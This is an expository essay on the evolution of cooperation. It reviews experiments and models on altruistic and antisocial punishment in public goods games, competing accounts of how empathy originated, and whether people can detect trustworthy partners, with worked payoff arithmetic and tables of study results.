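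More than 80% of the students punished someone at least once. Most punishment came from students who had contributed more than average and was directed at those who had contributed less. Contributions rose as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had used it, and fell when it was no longer possible. About three quarters of the students contributed 5 units or less in the last round without punishment, while about three quarters contributed 15 or more in the last round with it.

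Fehr and Gächter thought anger motivated the punishment. They asked participants to imagine that they had contributed 16 units, that two others had contributed 14 and 18, and that they happened to meet the fourth, who had contributed 2. Nearly half rated their anger at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. When participants imagined being the free rider, they expected the others to be even angrier, which may be why the mere possibility of punishment had such an immediate effect.

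Answers about an imaginary meeting don't show that anger caused the punishment in the game. Later evidence is better. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* cites several experiments in which making people angry increased how often they punished. Its main result, from a prisoner's dilemma, is that people punished less when they could tell the other player how they felt, but not when they could only express their feelings in private. This suggests that angry people punish partly to get a message across, as the deterrence account would predict.

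In *Moral emotions as determinants of third-party punishment*, Nelissen and Zeelenberg (2009) manipulated anger and guilt separately and found that either could lead uninvolved observers to punish. Brain scans reported in *The neural basis of altruistic punishment* (2004) suggest that people also enjoy punishing cheats. Punishment that reduced a cheat's earnings activated a region associated with reward more than purely symbolic punishment did. These findings concern motives, and an enjoyable motive could have evolved for the avenger's benefit as easily as for the group's.

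### Does the group gain?

Punishment can raise contributions and still leave the group poorer. In Fehr and Gächter's game, each unit spent on punishment destroys 4 units in total, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, while each extra unit contributed gains the group 0.6. A unit of punishment therefore has to raise later contributions by almost 7 units before the group gains from it. If the target responds by contributing 2 more units in every round, the group needs four rounds to come out ahead.

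Two experiments from 2008 are broadly consistent with this arithmetic. Anna Dreber and colleagues added punishment as a third option in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated more but earned no more on average, and the highest earners rarely punished. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared public goods games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the long games, punishment eventually raised earnings, because once cooperation was established, the threat of punishment was usually enough to maintain it.

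A much larger experiment suggests that both results are special cases. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people and varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. They ran each version with and without punishment, looked for patterns in the results, and then tested those patterns in 20 new pairs of games. They scored earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group gets if nobody contributes and 1 is what it gets if everybody does.

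| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Average contribution, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Earnings score, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Earnings score, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Best result for punishment, second wave | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Worst result for punishment, second wave | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The second wave's smaller fall in average earnings could be due to chance, but the differences between games were larger than chance would explain. Whether players could chat mattered most, perhaps because groups could agree on what they expected and who deserved punishment. How much a penalty took from its target, relative to its cost to the punisher, mattered least. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only if players could chat. This is hard to reconcile with the 50-round experiment, in which they couldn't, although Alsobay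 and colleagues' games lasted at most 30 rounds.

They also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results. The average prediction of each group was barely more accurate than assuming that every game would turn out the same, and none of the 553 people did as well as the researchers' statistical model.

The average loss partly reflects how well these groups did without punishment. When people already contribute 73%, punishment has little room to raise contributions, whereas in Fehr and Gächter's experiments contributions collapsed without it. For the theory of strong reciprocity, it matters which of these situations ancestral groups were usually in. Their members could certainly talk and dealt with each other for years, and punishment did best under those conditions.

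### A model in which punishment raises welfare

Theorists have tried to work out when punishment could benefit a whole population. Sasaki and Uchida, in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, use a one-sided version of the donation game, in which people meet at random and only one of each pair can help. Everyone can see whether another person's reputation is good or bad. "Integrated strong reciprocators" who received help in the previous round help the next person regardless of reputation. Those who didn't receive help still help people with good reputations, but punish people with bad ones, at a loss to themselves.

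Only people who follow these rules exactly keep a good reputation. As long as there are defectors, someone who helps everybody and never punishes gets a bad reputation, and reciprocators punish that person too. This builds punishment of non-punishers into the model. Unconditional helpers always do worse than defectors, because others treat the two alike and only the helpers lose something by helping.

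The population can settle into a stable mixture of reciprocators and defectors in which both earn the same payoff. With b = 3, c = 1 and a cost of 0.5 for each act of punishment, Sasaki and Uchida's formulas give the following results.

| Loss to the person punished | Share of reciprocators needed at the start | Share of reciprocators in the stable mixture | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | Any | 50% | 0.75 |
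| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 23% | 63% | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 70% | 1.13 |

Punishment that hurts the target no more than it hurts the punisher lowers the average payoff. Punishment that hurts the target three times as much raises the average payoff by half, though it remains well below the 2 that everyone would get if everyone helped. Punishment also makes cooperation harder to start, because reciprocators, who can spread from a tiny minority without it, die out if they begin below the share in the second column.

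The defectors are useful because their presence gives unconditional helpers a bad reputation. In a simpler version, where reciprocators respond only to reputation and don't pass on help they have received, punishment eventually eliminates the defectors. Unconditional helpers can then multiply without getting a bad reputation, until defectors return and take over. If keeping track of reputations lowers payoffs at all, this simpler version always ends in universal defection, but cooperation in the integrated version can survive a small loss.

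The model assumes that nobody makes mistakes and that everyone agrees about everyone else's reputation. Contrite tit for tat fails when two players disagree about who was at fault, and a rule that requires people to punish whoever they think is bad might well fail for the same reason. The model also has no competition between groups. Reciprocators survive because their good reputation brings them help, so punishing benefits the individual who does it. The model shows how a population could benefit from punishment that evolved for another reason.

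### Punishing the wrong people

In most of the early experiments, participants punished free riders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found in 2008 that this was partly because of where researchers had run the experiments. They ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, in groups that stayed together for ten rounds. In some cities, students punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, about as harshly as they punished free riders. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. The table gives average contributions out of 20 in eight of the cities.

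| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment made no clear difference to contributions in five of the 16 cities. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a correlation of −0.90. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where more people thought tax evasion or fare-dodging could be justified.

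Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Players never learned who had punished them, but they had reason to suspect high contributors, and people who had lost money to punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. Some may simply resent people who make them look bad. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* reports that habitual free riders and cooperators got similarly angry at people who contributed less than they did, but free riders were angrier at people who contributed more. Free riders also paid to punish others. This helps with the second-order problem, since there are more punishers than the theory assumes, but it is evidence against a distinct type of person who both cooperates and punishes.

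In a 2008 experiment by Nikos Nikiforakis, players learned who had punished them and could punish that person in return. They did so about a quarter of the time. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, contributions fell, and groups earned less than they did without punishment. Retaliation doesn't always have such severe effects. Astrid Hopfensitz and Ernesto Reuben found that it made punishment much more expensive but didn't stop people from cooperating or punishing later. Guilt helped sustain cooperation in their experiment, because players who felt guilty when punished were less inclined to retaliate and more inclined to cooperate afterwards. Those who felt only anger retaliated.

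That result supports the part of strong reciprocity that concerns shame and guilt, and it shows how much the effect of punishment depends on the offender accepting it as fair. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (Ke, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which punishment gets harsher as defection spreads. In one example, the population can get stuck with universal defection and the harshest possible punishment if punishment is poorly targeted at defectors, while about half the population cooperates under moderate punishment if it is well targeted. The model doesn't address the second-order problem, because its punishers give up nothing by punishing.

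### Do witnesses punish?

Another weakness of public goods experiments as evidence for altruistic punishment is that a free rider takes advantage of everyone in the group, so each punisher is also a victim and may just want revenge. A better test is third-party punishment, by someone the offence did not harm. In the usual version, one player decides how much money to give another, and a third can pay to reduce the first player's earnings. Many third players do this when the first player gives little.

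Pedersen and colleagues argue that this design exaggerates people's willingness to punish. The third player can do nothing except punish, so participants who punish by mistake, or because they want to do something, raise the measured amount of punishment. The victim sees the outcome, so participants have an audience. Participants usually decide in advance how they would respond to each possible amount. This suggests to them that their responses should vary, and it requires them to predict their own feelings. Researchers have also measured anger without separating it from envy, even though people who report one usually report the other.

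They therefore ran a version without these features. In the first round, 315 students either had money at stake or watched someone else who did. Everyone had $5, and one player, actually a computer program, took either $4 or nothing from its partner. In the second round, participants could give that player money, do nothing, or pay 25 cents for each dollar they removed from that player. Nobody else would see what they did.

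Of the 61 victims of the theft, 21 punished the thief, and 13 of them removed at least the $4 that the thief had gained. Of the 65 witnesses, 11 punished the thief, and only two removed that much. The amount witnesses removed did not differ significantly from zero. Witnesses considered the theft as unfair as the victims did, but they were no angrier than people who had watched a player take nothing. They were more envious than those people. An extra group of witnesses, who started with the same $9 that the thief ended up with, were less envious than the other witnesses.

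Pedersen and colleagues then described the same game to other people and asked how they would react. In an online sample, 16% said they would remove at least $4, compared with 3% of the real witnesses who did. Among students at the same university, 6% said they would. The evidence that people overestimate how much they would punish is therefore stronger for the online group, but that group also differed from the real witnesses in age and background. Both groups predicted much more anger than the real witnesses had felt.

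The experiment doesn't show which features of the usual design matter, and 65 witnesses are too few to rule out that they have a weak tendency to punish. But it shows that victims are considerably more willing to punish than witnesses, which the deterrence account predicts and strong reciprocity does not. Norm enforcement should also depend on how serious the offence is, but *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* reports that it did not outside the laboratory, even though people said the more serious violation would bother them more.

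### From effects to origins

The experiments show that many people will pay to punish free riders they won't meet again, and that the prospect of punishment usually makes people contribute more. They could not show whether this behaviour evolved because it helped groups. People who punish in a one-shot game might be acting on emotions that evolved for repeated dealings, and a laboratory can't easily recreate the competition between groups that the theory depends on.

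Low earnings in the laboratory don't refute the theory, because groups don't necessarily compete on wealth. In a war, a group that wastes resources on punishment but gets everyone to fight may defeat a richer group whose members stay at home. The differences between cities fit the theory in one respect, since cultural selection can only work if groups have different norms. Joseph Henrich and colleagues also found in 2006 that populations in which people were more willing to punish tended to be more altruistic. But present-day institutions could produce both patterns. People who trust the police and courts may have less reason to take revenge on strangers, whether or not their ancestors' groups outcompeted others.

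More direct evidence would come from records of groups that competed. If the theory is right, groups that punished shirkers should have grown, absorbed their neighbours or attracted imitators more often than similar groups that didn't, and their success should have depended on the cooperation that punishment produced. Researchers could also hold a participant's own loss constant while varying the loss to the rest of the group. The participant's anger should rise with the group's loss if anger evolved to protect the group, but if it evolved to protect the individual, it should depend mainly on what the offence revealed about how the offender would treat the participant.

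## Is empathy a product of parental care or of exchange?

Unlike anger, which responds to what people have done, empathy responds mainly to what has happened to them. It often goes to someone who has nothing to give in return, as when a parent comforts a crying baby. For this reason, several researchers look for the origin of empathy in parental care and treat its role in exchange as a later development.

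The word "empathy" covers three abilities. Emotional contagion is catching another's feeling, as when one newborn's crying sets off others in the same room. Sympathetic concern, or compassion, is caring about another's trouble and wanting to relieve it. Perspective-taking is working out how a situation looks to someone else. Each can occur without the others. For example, a swindler has to understand his victims but doesn't have to care about them. Catching someone's distress can make people focus on themselves, a reaction psychologists call personal distress. De Waal describes young rhesus monkeys that embrace a screaming infant or pile on top of it, apparently to calm themselves.

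Trivers and Frank wrote about concern, and a 2019 mathematical model of reputations covers only perspective-taking. The care account covers contagion, concern and perspective-taking, but starts from contagion. Evidence about one of these abilities may therefore be of little use in explaining the others.

### Sympathy as an investment

In Trivers's account, sympathy directs help to those who need it most, because they benefit most and will be most grateful. Need also affects whether tit for tat can last. The condition is w ≥ c/b, where w is the chance of another round, c is the value of what the giver gives up, and b is its value to the receiver. Suppose Ann can give Bob food that is worth 1 to her, and worth 1.5 to him if he is well fed or 6 if he is starving. If he would do the same for her, the chance of another round must be at least two thirds for their exchange to last when the food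 is worth 1.5 to the receiver, but only one sixth when it is worth 6. The exchange account therefore predicts that compassion will respond to need, so evidence that it does so doesn't count against the account.

Help in times of need can decide who survives. Sznycer, Delton and colleagues (2019), in *The ecological rationality of helping others*, cite a study of the Shiwiar, who hunt and farm in the Ecuadorian Amazon. According to the study, 60% of the people sampled would have died without a network that shared such risks.

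But people in great need are often poor prospects for repayment. In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, Tooby and Cosmides (1996) compare them to borrowers, because those who most need a loan tend to be the worst credit risks. A person in need may still get help if they are hard to replace. Two friends who have hunted together for years may coordinate in ways that neither could manage with anyone else, so each loses a lot if the other dies. Sznycer and colleagues point out that this can lead to generosity even towards a gravely ill friend. This mutual dependence explains efforts to save the friend's life better than it explains sitting with a friend who is certain to die.

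Frank's account explains sympathy at the deathbed more easily, because sympathy that outlasts a friend's usefulness makes a person worth trusting. A review of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books gives an example of a feeling that resists calculation: a shopper refuses to buy fruit from apartheid South Africa, even after hearing an apparently convincing argument that a boycott will not help. Sympathy would have to be about as resistant to calculation to make anyone a reliable friend. Neither Trivers's account nor Frank's offers an obvious explanation for the pity people feel for an injured bird.

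### Sympathy as extended parenting

In 2002, Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal proposed that perceiving another's emotional state automatically activates a similar state in the observer. De Waal argues that this sensitivity evolved first in parents, because birds and mammals that noticed their offspring's needs left more descendants. Animals could then respond in the same way to other companions. Mammals still make distress calls as adults, which suggests that the calls still benefit them. Primates clean each other's wounds, and male macaques injured while trying to join a new group often return temporarily to their native group, where they are more likely to get this care.

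The psychologist Daniel Batson reaches a similar view from experiments on people. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he argues that empathic concern produces a motive whose "ultimate goal" is the other person's welfare, meaning that a person wants it for its own sake, not that it is the motive's evolutionary function. He suggests that the evolutionary basis may be parental nurturance that people came to extend beyond their own children. When a reader pressed him on this in the comments on the essay, he agreed that the idea left many questions to answer.

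One question is why humans extended empathy so far. *In the Light of Evolution* (2011) reports that other primates, including the great apes, help in fewer ways than humans do, and typically help only close kin, mates and partners who reciprocate. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues that this is because human mothers, unlike other ape mothers, needed grandmothers, older children and others to help feed and carry their young. Babies who were good at reading and charming several carers would have survived more often, and adults would have become used to responding to other people's children.

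William Hamilton's rule for help between relatives makes parental care a plausible origin for empathy. A tendency to help relatives can spread if rb > c, where r is their genetic relatedness (one half for a parent and child), b is the benefit to the recipient, and c is the loss to the helper. When b = 3 and c = 1, a parent who helps their child gains the equivalent of 1.5 for a loss of 1. If the same parent helps a stranger's child, r is close to zero, so the parent loses 1 and gains almost nothing. An explanation based on parental care must therefore include a reason why selection did not confine empathy to offspring. Perhaps mistakes were rare or did little harm, or perhaps helping others brought benefits of its own.

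One such benefit is fitness interdependence, which Athena Aktipis and colleagues set out in 2018 as a general explanation of cooperation. Two people are interdependent if each one's survival and reproduction affect the other's, as when they are raising a child together or paddling the same canoe. If a fraction s of any gain or loss to Bob passes on to Ann, she benefits from helping him when sb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, s must exceed one third, the same threshold as for relatedness in Hamilton's rule and for the chance of another round in tit for tat. Interdependence needs less policing than reciprocity, though, because Ann gains from Bob's survival even if he never learns that she helped.

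### Rats, monkeys and apes

If empathy began with parenting, simple forms of it should occur in many birds and mammals, including those that rarely trade favours. De Waal cites experiments in which rats and pigeons temporarily stopped a learned behaviour when it hurt another animal. Mice that saw other mice in pain reacted more strongly to their own pain. Some monkeys refused to pull a chain that gave them food when it also shocked a companion. De Waal accepts that the monkeys may only have wanted to avoid the unpleasant arousal caused by the companion's reaction.

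Helping is better evidence of concern than avoiding harm. In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason reported that rats learned to open a tube in which a cagemate was trapped, but left alone tubes that were empty or contained objects. Alan Silberberg and colleagues objected in 2014 that the free rats may simply have wanted company. The rats in the 2011 study opened the tube even when this released the cagemate into a separate compartment, which counts against the objection unless they were continuing a habit formed when opening the tube did bring them company.

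Apes provide richer evidence through consolation, in which a bystander comforts an animal that has just lost a fight, for instance by putting an arm around it. De Waal and his colleagues recorded hundreds of cases in chimpanzees. Bystanders approached victims more often than they approached aggressors, and they approached victims of serious attacks more often than victims of mild ones. Other researchers have since seen consolation in wild chimpanzees, large-brained birds and human children. One objection is that a bystander may be protecting itself, because a badly beaten chimpanzee might attack whoever is near. If so, bystanders should mostly approach victims that tend to attack others after losing a fight, whereas bystanders acting out of concern should approach friends.

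When de Waal and Filippo Aureli looked for consolation in monkeys with the same method, they found none. Monkey mothers are attentive, so parental care can't be enough to produce consolation. De Waal argues that it also requires some understanding of the other's situation. That explanation became less convincing in 2016, when James Burkett, de Waal and colleagues reported a form of consolation in prairie voles, small rodents in which both parents care for the young. The voles groom a familiar vole that has been through something stressful out of their sight. They stopped when the researchers blocked the action of oxytocin, a hormone involved in maternal care, in one part of the brain. This result links consolation to parenting more directly than the ape observations do. But the voles didn't groom strangers in this way, so the result doesn't explain how concern came to extend to strangers.

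### Empathy for people who behave badly

The accounts differ most clearly over people who are suffering but have treated others unfairly. In the simplest version of the care account, concern depends on signs of need and helplessness, whatever the person has done. The exchange account predicts less concern for cheats, because they are unlikely to return help.

In *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2006) scanned the brains of 16 men and 16 women as they watched other people in pain. Each volunteer first played a money game with two actors. The volunteer could send an actor 10 points, the actor could send back up to 10, and the experimenters tripled whatever was sent. One actor returned large amounts and the other small ones. The volunteer then lay in the scanner with an actor on each side, while coloured arrows showed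 who was about to get a shock to the hand and whether it would be painful.

When the fair player was in pain, both men and women showed more activity in parts of the brain that also respond to one's own pain, especially the fronto-insular cortex. When the unfair player was in pain, the women's response was slightly but not significantly weaker, while the men's response in the fronto-insular cortex disappeared. The men also showed more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region associated with reward, and the increase was larger in men who expressed a stronger desire for revenge. On average, men wanted revenge more than women did (Cohen's d of about 0.85).

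Sixteen people of each sex are too few to settle whether men and women differ in general. Singer and colleagues compared the sexes directly for activity in the nucleus accumbens. For the fronto-insular cortex, they report a significant effect in men and none in women, which is weaker evidence of a difference than a direct comparison. They suggest that physical punishment may have provoked men more than a financial or psychological penalty would have, and they call for further experiments. The study also doesn't show whether men responded to past unfairness or to poor prospects for future cooperation, since the unfair player had cheated them and was also the worse future partner.

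Sznycer and colleagues separated the feeling of compassion from the decision to help. In their first experiment, 132 students read a passage supposedly written by a stranger in the same room. The passage described the stranger either as having been ill for most of the previous year and unable to afford extra time to graduate, or as happy and planning to study abroad. The students then made ten private choices between money for themselves and $19 for the stranger, knowing that one choice might be carried out. They gave up about $11 on average to help the needy stranger and about $5 to help the happy one.

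In the second experiment, 156 other students also saw how the stranger had supposedly chosen between taking money and giving them money. The generous stranger had a welfare tradeoff ratio of 0.8 and the selfish one a ratio of zero, but both had given the student the same total amount. Students gave up about $13 to deliver $21 to the generous stranger and about $6 to deliver it to the selfish one. Need increased giving to selfish strangers, perhaps because someone in desperate trouble can't afford to be generous, but made no difference when the stranger was generous. However, the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant.

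In the third experiment, the stranger was always needy, and 86 students rated their compassion after seeing the stranger's choices. They gave up about $14 for a generous stranger and $9 for a selfish one, but their average compassion was almost the same, at 4.2 and 4.3 on a seven-point scale. This suggests that compassion responds to need, as the care account predicts, while the decision to help also depends on how good a partner the other person seems. However, the question used in these experiments asked students how they had felt while reading the passage, before they learned of the stranger's choices, so they may have accurately reported a sympathy that had since faded.

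### Forgiving a defector

Empathy can also make people help someone who has just let them down. Batson and Moran (1999), in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma*, used a one-shot game to test whether feeling empathy makes people cooperate. Batson and Ahmad (2001), in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, made the test harder by telling 60 women that the other player had already defected. Of the women whom the researchers had led to feel empathy, 45% chose not to defect in return, compared with 5% of the others.

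In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a woman who cared only about the outcome would cooperate with a known defector if she valued the other's welfare at more than a third of her own. The exchange account has trouble explaining such cooperation, because the partner had already cheated and there was no later round in which to return the help. The care account explains it well, though 55% of the women led to feel empathy still defected. Batson himself thinks empathy probably plays little part in most economic games, where players usually know nothing about each other's troubles.

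Empathy and generosity can be advantages in a repeated game even if they look like weaknesses in a one-shot game. *The benefits of empathy* (Rumble, Van Lange and Parks, 2010) found that accidental defections, comparable to arriving late for a meeting because of unexpected traffic, reduced cooperation in general, but not when empathy motivated it. *Promoting cooperation and trust in noisy situations* (Klapwijk and Van Lange, 2009) found that a partner's generosity helped protect both trust and cooperation from such accidents.

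Empathy might therefore supply the forgiveness in generous tit for tat. Suppose it led people to overlook 45% of defections, as in Batson and Ahmad's experiment, and to retaliate against the rest. With b = 3 and c = 1, a partner would still do better to cooperate as long as the chance of another round was at least 1/(3 × 0.55), or about 61%. Neighbours who meet every week have a higher chance than that of meeting again, so this much empathy would rarely invite exploitation among them.

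Empathy's benefit to groups is less clear. Batson and Ahmad (2009) argue in *Empathy-induced altruism* that concern for one person can lead people to favour that person at everyone else's expense, and sometimes threatens the collective good more than selfishness does. Parents who put their own child first have much the same effect, so this partiality is easier to explain if concern evolved for looking after individuals than for serving the group.

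### Seeing a judgment from the other side

Perspective-taking could have spread for different reasons. Masuda and Santos (2019), in *Social Psychology*, give an example in which Alice refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is a bad person, while Chloe, who is watching, thinks Bob is good. If Chloe judges Alice by her own opinion of Bob, she decides that Alice is bad, but if she takes Alice's point of view, she accepts that Alice had a good reason to refuse.

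*Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) models such judgments. People play one-shot donation games with many others, and observers give each donor a good or bad reputation. "Discriminators" help people they consider good and refuse people they consider bad. Opinions are private, so two people can disagree about the same person. E is the probability that an observer judges a donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient.

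The results depend on the social norm that observers use.

| Norm | Who gets a good reputation | What happens to perspective-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | People who help the good or refuse the bad | It can evolve and last |
| Shunning | Only people who help the good | It can evolve and last |
| Simple Standing | Everyone except people who refuse the good | It eventually disappears, and defectors take over |
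| Scoring | People who help anyone, good or bad | It makes no difference to reputations |

Stern Judging works so badly when nobody takes another's point of view because each round of judging increases disagreement. Suppose any two people disagree about 10% of the others. Whenever Chloe disagrees with Alice about a recipient, she condemns Alice, either for refusing someone good or for helping someone bad. Each observer therefore has a 10% chance of giving Alice a bad reputation. Two observers who saw her deal with different people will disagree about her with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Repeating the calculation gives about 30%, then 42%, and eventually 50%, when observers agree only as often as they would by chance. If observers take Alice's point of view instead, she keeps her good reputation with all of them, and only new mistakes cause disagreement.

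With b = 5, c = 1 and an error rate of 2%, Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that a higher E allowed cooperation to develop from a wider range of starting points under every norm except Scoring. When they then let people copy the E of those who did better, perspective-taking tended to reach high levels under Stern Judging, especially when the benefits of cooperation were large. One reason is that someone who wrongly condemns Alice will refuse to help her, and may then lose the good opinion of observers who think well of her. But a population can also end up with everyone defecting, where perspective-taking brings no advantage and its level drifts at random.

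The model assumes that Chloe can find out what Alice really thinks of Bob. Masuda and Santos list this among the open questions, and it matters because a selfish Alice could always claim that Bob deserved it. Radzvilavicius and colleagues themselves suggest that a population with complete perspective-taking might develop norms that label people bad just to avoid having to help them. The model gives a reason why reputation-based exchange could favour perspective-taking, but it doesn't explain compassion, because Chloe doesn't have to care about Alice or Bob.

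### Origin and later use

Empathy may have begun for one reason and persisted for another, just as feathers probably evolved before birds could fly and were then reshaped by flight. Parental care could have produced emotional contagion and concern, while exchange, interdependence and the demand for loyal friends could later have influenced whom people help. De Waal combines the two explanations in this way, and thinks that empathy directs help roughly as the theories of kin selection and reciprocal altruism predict.

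Why people feel concern for strangers remains in dispute. Sznycer and colleagues see this concern partly as a way to start new relationships. They note that pleas for one individual raise more help than pleas for thousands of anonymous people, and argue that this makes sense because only a particular person can become a friend. But parents also respond to a particular child, so the parental care account explains this difference equally well.

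Better evidence would come from how people respond to helpless individuals who are unlikely ever to return a favour. In 2005, Batson and colleagues reported that students felt more empathy for an injured child, dog or puppy than for an injured fellow student, although the student would have been the more useful exchange partner. This favours the care account of why people feel empathy, but not necessarily of how much they will give up to help.

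Children's development offers another test. De Waal cites a study in which one-year-olds, who were far too young to keep track of favours, tried to comfort relatives pretending to be sad or in pain. If exchange only reshaped an older capacity, young children should at first feel concern for almost anyone in distress and become choosier as they learn who treats them well. If concern instead evolved for finding cooperative partners, it should depend from the start on how others have treated the child.

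## Can people tell who is trustworthy or vengeful?

Emotions can evolve as commitments only if other people can detect them and mimics can't easily copy the signs. For example, sympathy that outlasts a friend's usefulness can win someone friends only if other people recognise it in advance. If Smith doesn't know that Jones would sue over a stolen briefcase, he steals it anyway, and Jones's temper only loses him money. If every timid person could look convincingly furious, Smith would learn to ignore furious looks, and Jones would still lose his briefcase.

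### Preferences that others can and cannot see

In Güth and Yaari's 1992 models, people choose what they prefer, and the preferences that bring higher material payoffs spread. In a trust game, for example, a trustor can keep 3 euros or send them to a trustee, who then receives 6. Guilt-prone trustees return 4 euros and selfish ones return nothing. If trustors can see which kind they face, they send money only to the guilt-prone, who earn 2 euros each while the selfish get nothing. Guilt therefore spreads, even if it starts out rare.

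If trustors can't see trustees' preferences and know only how common each kind is, sending the money is worthwhile when at least 75% of trustees are guilt-prone, since 0.75 × 4 = 3. But trustors then send money to everyone. Selfish trustees earn 6 euros and guilt-prone ones earn 2, so guilt-prone trustees become rarer until trustors stop sending money. After that, both kinds earn nothing, and guilt neither harms nor helps the trustees prone to it, because they never have occasion to feel it.

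In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (2001), Ely and Yilankaya prove a general version of this result. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. If selection acts on material payoffs and people can't see each other's preferences, behaviour has to settle into a Nash equilibrium of the material game, whatever people want. In the trust game, that means nobody trusts anyone. The proof assumes that people meet at random. If cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, cooperation can spread even when nobody can recognise a cooperator.

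In 2007, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya studied games in which people see a partner's preferences always, never or with some probability in between. When people always see them, a stable outcome has to be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give the players a higher average payoff. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* connects this result with the "secret handshake". Suppose everyone in the donation game defects and gets 0, and then a few newcomers appear who cooperate with each other and defect on everyone else. With b = 3 and c = 1, the newcomers get 2 when they meet each other and 0 when they meet anyone else, so they spread.

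Dekel and his colleagues also found that even a tiny chance of seeing a partner's preferences can make some inefficient equilibria unstable. Newcomers who cooperate only when they are certain of each other lose nothing by it, however rarely that happens. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that this result depends on certainty. If people get only almost uninformative hints, every strict equilibrium (one in which anybody who changed their choice would do worse) remains stable, no matter how often the hints come. Universal defection in the donation game is one such equilibrium, because a newcomer who cooperates after a vague hint will mostly be cooperating with ordinary defectors, and loses 1 each time.

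These models assume that people can see each other's preferences directly, so nobody can fake them. In life, people have to infer preferences from signs such as a smile or a scowl. Biologists call a sign that lets cooperators find each other a "greenbeard", after Richard Dawkins's imaginary gene that gives people a green beard and makes them help others who have one. A mutant with the beard but without the kindness would get help and give none. Frank and Hirshleifer argue that the emotion itself produces the sign, so people without the emotion find the sign hard to fake. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, reply that selection would favour any mutation that let defectors produce the sign as easily as cooperators do. They also mention a possible endless arms race between fakers and sceptical observers, in which cooperation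 is common and exploitation is rare.

### How accurate people need to be

Suppose that trustors in the trust game send money only to people who seem guilt-prone, and that they judge each trustee correctly with probability a. Guilt-prone trustees then earn an average of 2a euros and selfish ones 6(1 − a), so guilt-prone trustees earn more only if a exceeds 75%. There must also be enough guilt-prone trustees to make sending money worth the risk for trustors.

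| Accuracy of trustors' judgments | Average for a guilt-prone trustee | Average for a selfish trustee | Share of guilt-prone trustees needed for anyone to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 67% |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 0.06 | 3% |

At 60% accuracy, selfish trustees earn twice as much as guilt-prone ones, so guilt declines until nobody trusts anyone.

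Less accurate recognition is enough when cooperation is more productive. At 60% accuracy, guilt-prone trustees do better than selfish ones only if they keep more than two thirds of what a selfish trustee would keep. If half of all trustees are guilt-prone, a trustor also needs 5 euros back from an honest trustee to break even on average. Both conditions can hold only if sending the money multiplies it by more than five. Weak recognition might therefore support trust between people who can save each other's lives, but not in ordinary bargains.

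### Guessing after a conversation

In 1993, Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how accurately people can tell who will cooperate. They had 99 students talk in groups of three for 30 minutes. The students knew that each of them would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could promise to cooperate, but the promises weren't binding. If both players cooperated, each got $2, and if both defected, each got $1. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other player got nothing.

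Each student also predicted what the others would do. About three quarters of the choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right about four fifths of the time, and predictions of defection were right more than half the time. Someone who always predicted cooperation would have been right almost as often as the students were, but would have missed every defector.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with five others in which people talked face to face before a game they knew was coming. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that players predicted cooperation from partners who cooperated, divided by the odds that they predicted it from partners who defected. A ratio of 1 means chance accuracy. The combined ratio was 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). If people judge cooperators and defectors equally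 well, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 60% (interval about 54% to 65%). The 75% accuracy that guilt needs in the trust game above corresponds to a ratio of 9.

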